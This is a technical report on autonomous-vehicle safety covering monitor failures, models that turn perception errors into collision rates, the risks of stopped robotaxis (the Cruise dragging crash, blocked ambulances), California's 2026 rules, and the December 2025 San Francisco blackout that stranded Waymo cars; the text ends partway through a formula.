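A monitor can break like any other component. In their 2026 comparison of four designs, Drago and colleagues varied the share of failures that produce wrong output, rather than no output, from 10% to 50%. The average time before the car stopped for good increased with this share in the shared-monitor design and in AD-EYE, where a supervisor sets limits for the main channel. A monitor that produces no output triggers an emergency stop at once, while one that produces wrong output may lead to a slower, controlled stop. In AD-EYE, the unchecked fallback can also fail unnoticed, and the car then keeps driving without a working backup. The comparison modelled failed components, so its results do not show how well a working monitor handles a misread scene.

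A monitor can also become less effective without changing. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) explored in simulation whether further training of a driving network could weaken the safety monitor that checks it. To illustrate how this might happen, suppose the network makes 100 dangerous plans in a certain period and the monitor catches 90 of them. Retraining then removes 80 of the plans that the monitor would have caught and none of the 10 that it misses. The monitor now catches 10 of the remaining 20, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 50%.

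The car is no more dangerous than before, since ten dangerous plans still get through. But if the number of false alarms stays the same, the car now makes 90 needless interventions for each justified one, up from ten. A developer who measures the monitor only once, before the first release, would not notice this change and so have no reason to adjust the threshold.

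## How do perception errors become a vehicle-level failure rate?

Monitors and extra channels let some perception errors through, but most of those errors harm nobody. For example, a car that fails to detect a faster vehicle pulling away ahead won't hit it. A developer therefore needs to know how many errors of each kind end in a crash. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, 2022) proposes a formula for this.

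### Type I and Type II errors

A Type I error makes a situation look more dangerous than it is, because the system reports an object that does not exist or reports a real one as closer or slower than it is. A Type II error makes a situation look less dangerous, because the system misses an object or reports one as farther away or faster than it is. The two types therefore include measurement errors as well as false alarms and misses. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) had already made a similar distinction between "ghosts" and "misses".

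Oboril and colleagues count a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision, by causing a needless emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. For a car following another, they compare the gap with the minimum distance that the RSS rules require. If that minimum is 42 metres and the true gap is 30 metres, perceiving the gap as 45 metres is a relevant error because the planner would not brake, whereas perceiving it as 35 metres is not, because the planner would still brake. A relevant error is also severe if it can cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries.

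A crash also requires traffic that makes the error dangerous when it occurs. For a Type II error, this might be a stationary car ahead. For a Type I error, it might be a driver following too closely to react when the automated car brakes unnecessarily.

### From error rate to collision rate

Let e₁ and e₂ be the numbers of Type I and Type II errors per hour. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of driving time in which an error of that type would cause a collision. If errors and traffic situations are independent, the collision rate is

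C = e₁s₁ + e₂s₂,

and the MTBF is 1/C, where "failure" means a collision.

All four inputs change with speed and with the type of driving, such as motorway or city. Oboril and colleagues therefore calculate the sum separately for each type of driving m and speed range i, and weight it by the share of time spent there:

C = Σ_m p_m Σ_i p_(i,m) (e₁s₁ + e₂s₂)

A developer can use measured error rates to calculate an MTBF, or start from a target MTBF and calculate the error rate it allows. Oboril and colleagues leave out planning errors because they assume that a safety framework such as RSS prevents these errors from causing crashes.

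They applied the formula to German motorways, using HighD, a set of drone recordings of human drivers. They looked only at cars following others in a lane at 80 to 180 km/h. They treated a miss as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was slowing down, or if the car was less than five seconds from a collision:

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous traffic | Contribution |
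|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All | 100% | | 19.9% |

A miss at a random moment therefore has about a one-in-five chance of causing a crash. The target was one severe collision per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Dividing this by the crash probability of 0.199 gives a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues summarise the requirement as an error rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, but at exactly 10⁻⁵ their formula gives a collision every 500,000 hours, twice the target rate.

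*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses a human baseline of one severe accident per 100,000 hours of driving, and the target is ten times better, at one per million hours. The paper calculates a slightly better human figure, one per 130,000 hours, from 19,980 motorway accidents in 2019 that it classes as severe or fatal, 252.8 billion kilometres of driving and an assumed average speed of 100 km/h. For accidents with an injury, it puts the human figure at about one per 50,000 hours.

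The motorway study leaves out Type I errors, or false alarms. Oboril and colleagues calculated that a false alarm has noticeable consequences in this traffic only if the car brakes at 8 m/s² for more than about a second. At 130 km/h, a one-second alarm causes a severe collision only if the next car is less than 20 metres behind. This is roughly because one second of such braking slows the car by 29 km/h, and they regard a collision as severe when it changes a vehicle's speed by more than 30 km/h. The argument covers cars following one another on a motorway but not city traffic, where the two Zoox crashes happened.

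### How many errors is one error?

Oboril and colleagues also calculated a collision rate from measured perception errors. They tested PointPillars, a program that detects objects in lidar data, on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. It had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. From these they calculated 12.1 errors per hour and a severe collision about every 25 minutes. The error rate is over two million times what the target allows, but this was a single academic detector that found only about 90% of objects, and a real vehicle would combine several sensors.

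The calculation treats every frame as a new situation. Counting the three misses as three errors instead gives 2.1 errors per hour and a collision every 2.3 hours, almost six times as long as the interval from counting each frame. The required rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is just as ambiguous until a developer defines what counts as one error. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the problem and planned to add error duration to the model. They also found that the speed distribution kept changing as they added recordings, so HighD did not yet represent German motorway driving. An automated car that keeps longer gaps than the human drivers in HighD would spend less time in dangerous traffic.

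### The stops that the formula ignores

Since "failure" means a collision, a car that stops for a ghost on an empty road has not failed. A matching formula for unplanned stops would be

S = e₁h₁ + e₂h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are the probabilities that an error of each type leads to a stop. Type II errors stop a car mainly by causing a crash, which is so rare that the second term hardly matters. The same weighting by speed and type of driving applies.

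The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose one Type II error in five causes a severe collision, as on the German motorways. One Type I error in ten stops the car, and one in 100,000 causes a severe rear-end collision. With setting A, the system makes five severe Type II errors per million hours and one Type I error per 100 hours. Setting B lowers the braking threshold, which halves the Type II errors but produces ten times as many Type I errors.

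| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Time between collisions, Type II errors only | 1,000,000 hours | 2,000,000 hours |
| Time between collisions, both types | 909,000 hours | 667,000 hours |
| Time between needless stops | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |

When both types of error are included, setting B increases the number of severe collisions by about 36%. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, it also raises the number of needless stops from 10 to 100 a day. A developer who ignores Type I errors would choose setting B, believing it to be twice as safe.

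Which setting is safer depends on how often false alarms cause severe crashes. The two are equally safe if about one false alarm in 180,000 causes a severe crash. If the true figure is one in a million, setting B is safer, and the developer has to decide whether fewer crashes justify ten times as many stops, which requires more than the collision rate.

### Following a car from hazard to hazard

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a Markov model instead of a single product. The model has six states: driving normally, reacting to a false alarm, facing a hazard that the car recognised at once, facing one it recognised late, facing one it overlooked, and an accident, which ends the run.

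In the HighD dataset, at speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, a hazard lasted about four seconds on average and the next began about 18 seconds after it ended, which makes about 160 hazards an hour. If the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000, its chance of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving was almost 2%. If it overlooked five in 10,000, the chance was 8%.

Popov and colleagues' numbers only partly support their view that even the 2% figure is worse than human driving. At those speeds, 9,100 hours is about a million kilometres, so a 2% chance means roughly one accident per 50 million kilometres. For human drivers, they cite several million kilometres between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths, so the car compares badly only if most of its accidents are fatal.

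The weakest input is the probability that an overlooked hazard leads to an accident. Popov and colleagues had no data for it and assumed it was at most a few in 10,000. Oboril and colleagues use a formula in which every severe miss in dangerous traffic causes a crash. Several researchers worked on both models, which share much of their data, but the two values for this probability differ by a factor of thousands.

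Other results also follow from the assumptions. Overlooking a hazard for 3.2 seconds rather than 0.8 made no visible difference to safety, because the model gives each overlooked hazard a fixed chance of an accident, regardless of how long the car takes to notice it. A car at 115 km/h travels about 100 metres in 3.2 seconds, so the delay almost certainly matters on a real road. False alarms also barely affected safety, because Popov and colleagues had assumed that at most one in 100,000 would cause an accident. Their model has a state for false alarms, so they could have used it to estimate how much driving time such alarms disrupt, but they reported only accidents.

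The largest effect came from hazards that the car recognised correctly. The car meets about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours and recognises nearly all of them. If its response failed and caused an accident once in a million recognised hazards, the chance of an accident in that time was about 80%. This is a serious problem for models that leave out planning errors. However, the result depends on a broad definition of "hazard" that includes much ordinary motorway driving. A narrower definition would give the response fewer chances to fail.

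*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to eight driving states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates of moving between states came from a private dataset of recorded human driving. When the car missed one hazard in 1,000 but otherwise responded perfectly, its chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. When it detected every hazard but its driving decisions failed at an assumed rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance was 1.2%.

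Developers can use the 2025 model to find where better perception would help most. In the example, this was fast driving between intersections for serious accidents and slow driving at intersections for minor ones. The model's main weakness is again that the researchers had to assume the accident rates. They also allowed accidents only while the car was braking for a hazard, so the model leaves out cases where a car brakes for a nonexistent hazard and is hit from behind. Popov (2026) confirms in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that the intersection model omits false alarms.

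### Building the estimate from scenarios

BMW's method, described in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, starts with a list of dangerous scenarios instead of an average over all driving. For a brief event, the injury rate is

scenarios per hour × probability of a dangerous response × probability of a collision × probability of an injury.

In one illustrative example, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once every 50 hours, failing to react always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. To keep deaths in this scenario below one per billion hours, the system may fail to react in only one of every two million encounters.

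Engineers then replace these rough probabilities with measured ones. They use data from customers' cars to measure how often the scenario occurs and how fast traffic is moving, and track tests to measure how early each sensor detects the obstacle. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, connects these data to the collision speed and the risk of injury. The engineers draw thousands of random cases from the network and average the results.

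In the example, the first design produced about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios combined. The engineers could have made the sensors react sooner by removing a filter that waits for repeated readings, but this would have caused too much false braking. They could also have lowered the function's top speed, but then drivers could not have used it often enough. Instead, they limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane, because the obstructing vehicles came from that lane. Availability therefore influenced the design, even though the risk calculation counts only injuries.

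The method is only as complete as its list of scenarios, and the framework offers no way to guarantee that the list is complete. The method also requires far more data than a single error rate does.

### Is a good average enough?

A fleet can have a low collision rate and still pose a danger that the developer could easily have removed. For example, it might meet the target of a million hours between severe collisions even though all its collisions happen at one kind of junction, where the software regularly misses the stop sign.

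In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a high mean time between failures (MTBF) is necessary but not sufficient. Human accident figures include drunk and distracted drivers, whose mistakes a machine need not repeat. Society also expects drivers to avoid reckless behaviour even when it rarely causes a crash. They therefore also require the system to eliminate unreasonable risk and its provider to be open about where reasonable risk ends. The weakness of this requirement is that the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk rests on judgement.

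On its website, Mobileye applies different standards to perception and driving decisions. It counts a perception error only if a crash inevitably follows, and it multiplies the miss probability of its camera system by that of its radar and lidar system, which assumes that the two fail independently. For driving decisions, it aims for no accidents by following RSS. This is a far stronger claim than a developer could assume given the results of Popov and colleagues.

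Mobileye recognises that more caution is not always better. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest vehicle would drive slowly enough to stop for any child who might run out, but it would block traffic. Mobileye wants regulators to set the balance between safety and usefulness. It sees no such conflict in perception, where fewer errors make a car both safer and more useful. This is true of better sensing, but changing a detection threshold reduces either missed objects or false detections while increasing the other.

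The approaches differ in how they treat a needless stop that hurts nobody:

| Approach | Main inputs | Output | Harmless needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oboril and colleagues | Error rates, share of time in dangerous traffic | Severe collisions per hour | Ignored |
| Popov and colleagues, motorway model | Frequency of hazards, chance of overlooking them, assumed accident risks | Chance of an accident over time | Has a state for false alarms but no count of stops |
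| Popov and colleagues, intersection model | Changes between driving states, assumed failure rates | Chance of a serious or minor accident over time | Ignored |
| *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* | Scenario frequencies, sensor tests, injury data | Injuries per hour by severity | Outside the risk figure, but a limit on the design |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Collision record, stated limit of reasonable risk | Two requirements to meet | Not part of either requirement |

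### When bad weather raises both

Multiplying an average error rate by an average share of dangerous traffic is correct only if the two do not rise and fall together. In general,

average of (e₂ × s₂) = average e₂ × average s₂ + covariance of e₂ and s₂.

The covariance is positive if misses are more frequent when traffic is more dangerous, and the simple product then underestimates the collision rate. The following illustrative figures keep the averages close to those of the motorway study:

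| | Dry | Heavy rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 90% | 10% | |
| Severe misses per million hours | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| Share of time in dangerous traffic | 18% | 38% | 20% |
| Collisions per million hours | 0.36 | 12.2 | 1.54 |

Multiplying the averages gives one collision per million hours, but the true rate is 54% higher, so the MTBF falls to about 650,000 hours. Rain accounts for a tenth of the driving and almost four-fifths of the collisions. This error affects the estimate of needless stops less, because a false detection can stop a car whether or not anyone is close behind.

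Oboril and colleagues' formula can handle this if the developer treats rain as a separate type of driving. That requires enough recordings in the rain, but Oboril and colleagues advise using fewer, broader categories when data are scarce. A developer with little data is therefore likely to merge wet and dry driving, which hides the problem.

Dependence can also work in the other direction. A nearby car is usually easier to detect than a distant one, so misses may be less common in close traffic than the average suggests. Measuring the miss rate only during hazards would account for dependence in either direction. Popov and colleagues include the chance of overlooking an existing hazard in their models, but they tried a range of assumed values instead of measuring it in hazardous traffic.

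Rain affects braking as well as detection, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that modelling the two effects as independent can understate the risk. Suppose a car at 20 m/s normally detects an obstacle 60 metres away and needs 31 metres to stop. In rain it detects the obstacle at 35 metres and needs 46 metres to stop. Either change alone would leave enough room to stop, but together they cause a crash. If it rains 10% of the time, a model that treats the two changes as independent predicts that they coincide in 1% of driving, a tenth of the true figure.

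Popov (2026) makes the same objection to using one accident rate per mile for all conditions, and calculates a separate rate for each. The expected risk can then rise without any accidents if the car starts driving more often in conditions where it has had little testing.

A developer can also remove rain from the ODD. In the illustrative figures, this extends the time between collisions to 2.8 million hours but reduces driving time by a tenth. BMW's worked example, a traffic-jam function, excludes rain and prompts the driver to take over when rain starts. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must either continue outside its ODD or find somewhere to stop.

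## Is a stopped vehicle safe?

A driverless taxi will usually try to stop if it meets heavy rain that is outside its operational design domain (ODD), just as it would after a serious fault. The stop should end in a minimal risk condition (MRC), which SAE International defines by the risk of a crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) repeats that definition in its testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. But a stopped car can also do harm without a crash, for instance by delaying an ambulance.

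### Less motion, less risk

The MRC is based on the idea that a vehicle that moves less has fewer chances to hit anything. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that this assumes other road users can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Drivers on a quiet residential street usually can. On a motorway they may see the car too late, and an impact at 130 km/h has almost seven times the energy of one at 50 km/h. According to *Automated vehicles*, stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe, and the hard shoulder is the least risky place in most cases, though not always an acceptable one.

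A stopped vehicle can obstruct traffic and endanger people outside it. A train cannot steer around a car stopped on a rail crossing. In 2023 San Francisco's transport agency complained that robotaxis kept making unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocking buses, light rail and streetcars. At a fire, a stopped car may take up the space a fire engine needs, which can endanger people inside a building. A car blocking an ambulance endangers a patient who may be several streets away.

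*Automated vehicles* cites earlier work that judges an MRC by how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the stop. A rough formula combines these factors with the risk of the manoeuvre itself:

expected harm per hour of driving = f × (m + hT)

Here f is the number of stops per hour, m is the expected harm from the manoeuvre, h is the expected harm per minute of standing in that position, and T is the number of minutes until the car leaves.

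Whether a stopped car should move can depend on T, the time until help arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a car with a damaged sensor has stopped in a motorway lane, where the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 per minute. On the shoulder the chance would be 1 in 100,000 per minute, but driving there has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a collision. If T is 30 minutes, the total risk is about 3% if the car stays in the lane and 0.23% if it moves. If T is two minutes or less, the car should stay where it is.

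### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, recount that the robotaxi braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled towards the side of the road. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The pedestrian ended up pinned almost entirely under the rear of the car.

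After most collisions, the side of the road is a better place to stop than a traffic lane. In this crash, driving there was dangerous because the software no longer had any record of the person under the car. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, reject the company's portrayal of the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. They argue that a car that has just hit a pedestrian should not move until it has located that person.

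The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise had allegedly paused its video before it showed the dragging. The company never regained the permit. Its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi service, and in February 2025 the company announced that the service would not return.

Cruise was already in trouble over stopped cars. In August 2023, days after another state agency allowed it to run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it considered too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

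### Ambulances and fire engines

By August 2023, emergency services in San Francisco had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Eleven of the 74 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents injured anyone, which would be hard to do because a patient who dies after a delayed ambulance ride might have died anyway.

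The counts are also hard to turn into a rate, because they do not include the miles driven or the number of emergency calls, and many stops went unreported. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority estimated that the known cases were a fraction of all unplanned stops. Most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice a stranded car, and many witnesses would not think to call 911. The stops that blocked travel lanes seemed to last from a few minutes to several hours.

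In 2026 a driverless car stalled in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a fatal shooting. Tandon and colleagues report that first responders had to steer the car out of the way by hand. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* describes an incident in which as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews.

In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, responded with *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, which reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA did not say how many incidents there had been. It called developers to meetings that month and threatened enforcement. In its letter to them, it described the problem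 as a functional insufficiency and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

Crash statistics leave out most of this harm. The Streetsblog USA opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) accepts that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers but argues that federal tests should also cover exceptional situations. For example, a manufacturer would have to show what its car does when a police officer overrides a traffic light, and what a remote assistant may authorise.

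### Should the definition of safety change?

Under ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. A car that stops outside a fire station as its designers intended has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as built, but Koopman and Widen argue that it is still based on the assumption that most losses will come from crashes. UL 4600, a US standard written for autonomous vehicles, is broader and includes damage to property and the environment. It allows developers to define acceptable risk in their own safety case.

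Koopman and Widen propose wider definitions:

| Term | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or loss | Physical injury to people | Any adverse outcome, including injury, damage to property or the environment, and costs imposed on society |
| Risk | Probability of harm, combined with its severity | Probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to stakeholders |
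| Safety | Absence of unreasonable risk | Compliance with all safety constraints, as shown by a safety case |

A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. For example, a robotaxi must leave the travel lane when a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, whatever collision risk the software estimates, or must avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Koopman and Widen prefer such rules because few developers could analyse every effect of their cars on a city's traffic and emergency services.

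Constraints can also rule out outcomes that look good in total. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 15 of every 100 people killed were pedestrians before, 30 of the 50 people still killed would be pedestrians afterwards. A developer who counted only total deaths would accept this, but a limit on pedestrian deaths would rule it out.

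The new definition of loss can be criticised for covering too much. Koopman and Widen's list of safety problems includes robotaxis drawing passengers away from public transport, which is safer than travelling by car. If every harm to society is a loss, an ordinary traffic jam becomes a safety problem, and safety becomes hard to distinguish from availability. They allow engineers to give some losses a very low severity, but someone still has to choose the severities. Constraints can also conflict. If a fire engine had approached the Cruise car after the collision, one rule would have required the car to move and another would have required it to stay still.

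NHTSA's letter applies the term "functional insufficiency" to blocked ambulances, which suggests that the existing vocabulary may be flexible enough. Koopman and Widen anticipated this argument. They argue that a company whose main aim is compliance will choose whichever reading of a standard costs least, so the standard should state what it covers.

### The case for stopping

Driving on after a fault also carries risks, and a short manoeuvre is much easier to verify than the rest of a journey. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in five seconds, so its developer has to show that the remaining equipment will work for that long. Driving on for another half hour would require the equipment to work for 360 times as long. If it fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance of a second failure is about 1 in 7 million during the stop and 1 in 20,000 during the half-hour drive.

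Stopping also limits the damage from an undiagnosed failure. A car that stays stationary cannot drive into anyone, whatever is wrong with its software. Other road users may still hit it or need the space it occupies, but its own speed no longer adds to the severity of a collision. An engineer can make this argument without listing every fault that might cause a stop.

However, the car must stay under control until it stops. In October 2021 an automated test car from Pony.ai shut down its driving system because a diagnostic function wrongly flagged a harmless rounding error as a location mismatch. The car hit a road sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the committee's account.

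Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, base their safety argument for remotely driven cars on stopping. Nobody can guarantee a reliable enough radio connection, so they ask the developer to guarantee a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) instead. They do not claim that every stop is safe. Several of the same researchers had earlier concluded from a simulation that braking in a straight line after losing the connection could be unsafe. They simulated a car doing this on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, and varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time.

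This weakens the case for simple straight-line braking, which is easy to verify because it needs almost no information about the road. Brettin and colleagues argue that a true MRM has to take the surroundings into account, so the car needs working perception and planning when one of them may have failed.

### Getting the car moving again

Remote driving could clear a stranded car, but it can also create a new problem. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot handle construction sites and calls a remote driver to steer it through one. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver can no longer control the car. The car's automated driving system (ADS) is outside its ODD, so it may not be able to stop the car safely either. Brettin and colleagues would allow remote driving only where a dedicated on-board system can complete an MRM alone.

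This rule would leave some stranded cars waiting for a person to reach them. The loss of availability depends on how much more the dedicated system can handle than the ADS. The dedicated system has an easier task because it only has to stop the car. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a worked example but do not measure how many places the system would cover.

*Automated vehicles* looks at the decisions that follow when a privately owned car stops. It lists almost 30 reasons for an MRM, from a failed power supply to passengers interfering with the controls. A remote operator first has to find out which one applies and whether the cause has gone. If it has, and the car passes a health check, the car may rejoin traffic. Otherwise the operator can leave it where it is or let it "limp" to a better place. Limping is also risky because the connection may drop, the damaged car may swerve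 into the next lane, and it may surprise drivers who expect it to stay still.

To explore these choices, groups of up to eight specialists drew "scenario trees" of yes-or-no questions for five causes. In most branches, the car reached an MRC safely. Many sequences ended with a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, which places a heavy burden on the operator. The trees contain no probabilities, so they show which decisions can arise but not how often.

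Sometimes a stopped car faces an unacceptable risk whether it stays or moves. *Automated vehicles* suggests that a car should perhaps not drive where its MRM would leave it in that position, even if it can handle the driving. A motorway section without a hard shoulder might then fall outside the ODD. This would make the car safer after a fault, but it could not use that route even when it had no fault.

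Tandon and colleagues would rather make the car better at responding to people. They want it to recognise police officers and road workers, follow gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from a remote operator. Emergency crews often have only seconds to spare, and a car that could follow an instruction such as "back up and let the ambulance through", as human drivers routinely do, could clear the road before anyone had to climb in.

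The evidence for this approach is still thin. Tandon and colleagues base their case on 11 publicly reported incidents, five of them from a single hearing and one involving a food delivery robot. The 11 include the Cruise dragging, although that car did further harm by moving after it had stopped. Cars that follow instructions could also be easier to manipulate. In 2023 activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car that obeyed gestures would have to distinguish a police officer from a prankster in a yellow jacket.

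### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before starting an MRM. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, usually braking at no more than 4 m/s². The original version had the car stop in its lane, but later amendments also allow lane changes. The UN's broader rules on automated driving rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, which must cover what the vehicle does when it cannot continue.

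According to *Automated vehicles*, under the EU's type-approval rules a fully automated vehicle may leave the MRC only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The manufacturer's manual sets out the rest of the procedure. In Germany, a remote supervisor checks the manoeuvres that the ADS proposes and approves one, or suggests an alternative if the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot move the car, only a driver at the scene may do so, which could lengthen a blockage. *Automated vehicles* found no detailed requirements for ending a stop in EU, German, Swiss or US federal rules.

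California's rules deal with blocked roads more directly. The California DMV announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. A car that has broken down inside the area cannot drive out, so someone still has to move it.

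Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations" to the DMV, which had previously learned of them from social media and the news. A driverless car is immobilized when it stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. Each report gives the road's speed limit, how many minutes passed before a human drove the car, and the attempts to move it before then. It also states whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time.

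These reports partly address Steiner's complaint that California's public data did not show where cars get stuck. However, the definition of an immobilisation excludes a car that waits in a lane for a remote assistant's advice and then drives on by itself, because advice does not count as remote driving. This applies even if the car blocks the lane for ten minutes. The definition also excludes stops outside the travel lane.

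The duty applies to both testing and commercial service. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that applies to deploy a Level 4 or 5 system must also summarise its immobilisations from the previous 12 months. Hard-braking reports cover only vehicles with a testing permit. A report is due when a car on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph slows by 3 m/s or more while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. The DMV has dropped its older disengagement reports.

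Neither the DMV's announcement nor the committee's overview mentions a general cap on how often or how long a car may block traffic. The DMV can now respond to repeated blockages by restricting a company's fleet size, area or operating hours without revoking its permit. Police can also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the police power starts on 1 July 2026, while the committee gives 1 January. The committee points out that the notices carry no specified penalty.

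Parking fines cost the companies little. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, totaling $65,065, or about $110 each, according to Popular Science.

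## What happens when many vehicles stop or ask for help at once?

When a robotaxi gets stuck, its operator can have a remote assistant advise it or can send someone to move it. Operators hire enough people for the usual number of problems, which works as long as cars get stuck at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco gave hundreds of Waymo cars the same problem within a few hours.

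### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark over a wide area. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and it waits until someone answers.

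The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, asked what had gone wrong. Waymo (2026) answered in January, and the city responded in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars have little trouble with them |
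| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car blocks its route and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall of its cars |
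| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives most of its reports of stuck cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. These stops add up to at least 53 hours. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 64 needed a person to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge.

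The city identified only 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it may have missed some because its staff had more urgent work. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The number of stops that seriously obstructed someone probably lies between the two totals. Both filings were also advocacy, since Waymo was arguing that the event called for no new rules and the city was asking for some.

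Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor resorted to texting Waymo's co-chief executive five times in three hours with the locations of stranded cars, according to Mass Transit's *CA*.

Waymo resumed service the next day where the power was back. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. The city asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and exercises to test them. The California DMV was already drafting its April 2026 rules before the blackout, but they cover the related risk of lost communication. Its *Order to Adopt* requires companies to certify that they use a redundant communications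 network and to describe what their cars do when the connection fails.

### Why the confirmation check failed

For a single car, the check is sensible because it takes only a few seconds at a junction and may prevent a crash. Waymo introduced it "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, when the fleet was small. The delay also depends on how many other cars request help at the same time, which an analysis of one vehicle leaves out.

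The average number of busy assistants is

N × r × s,

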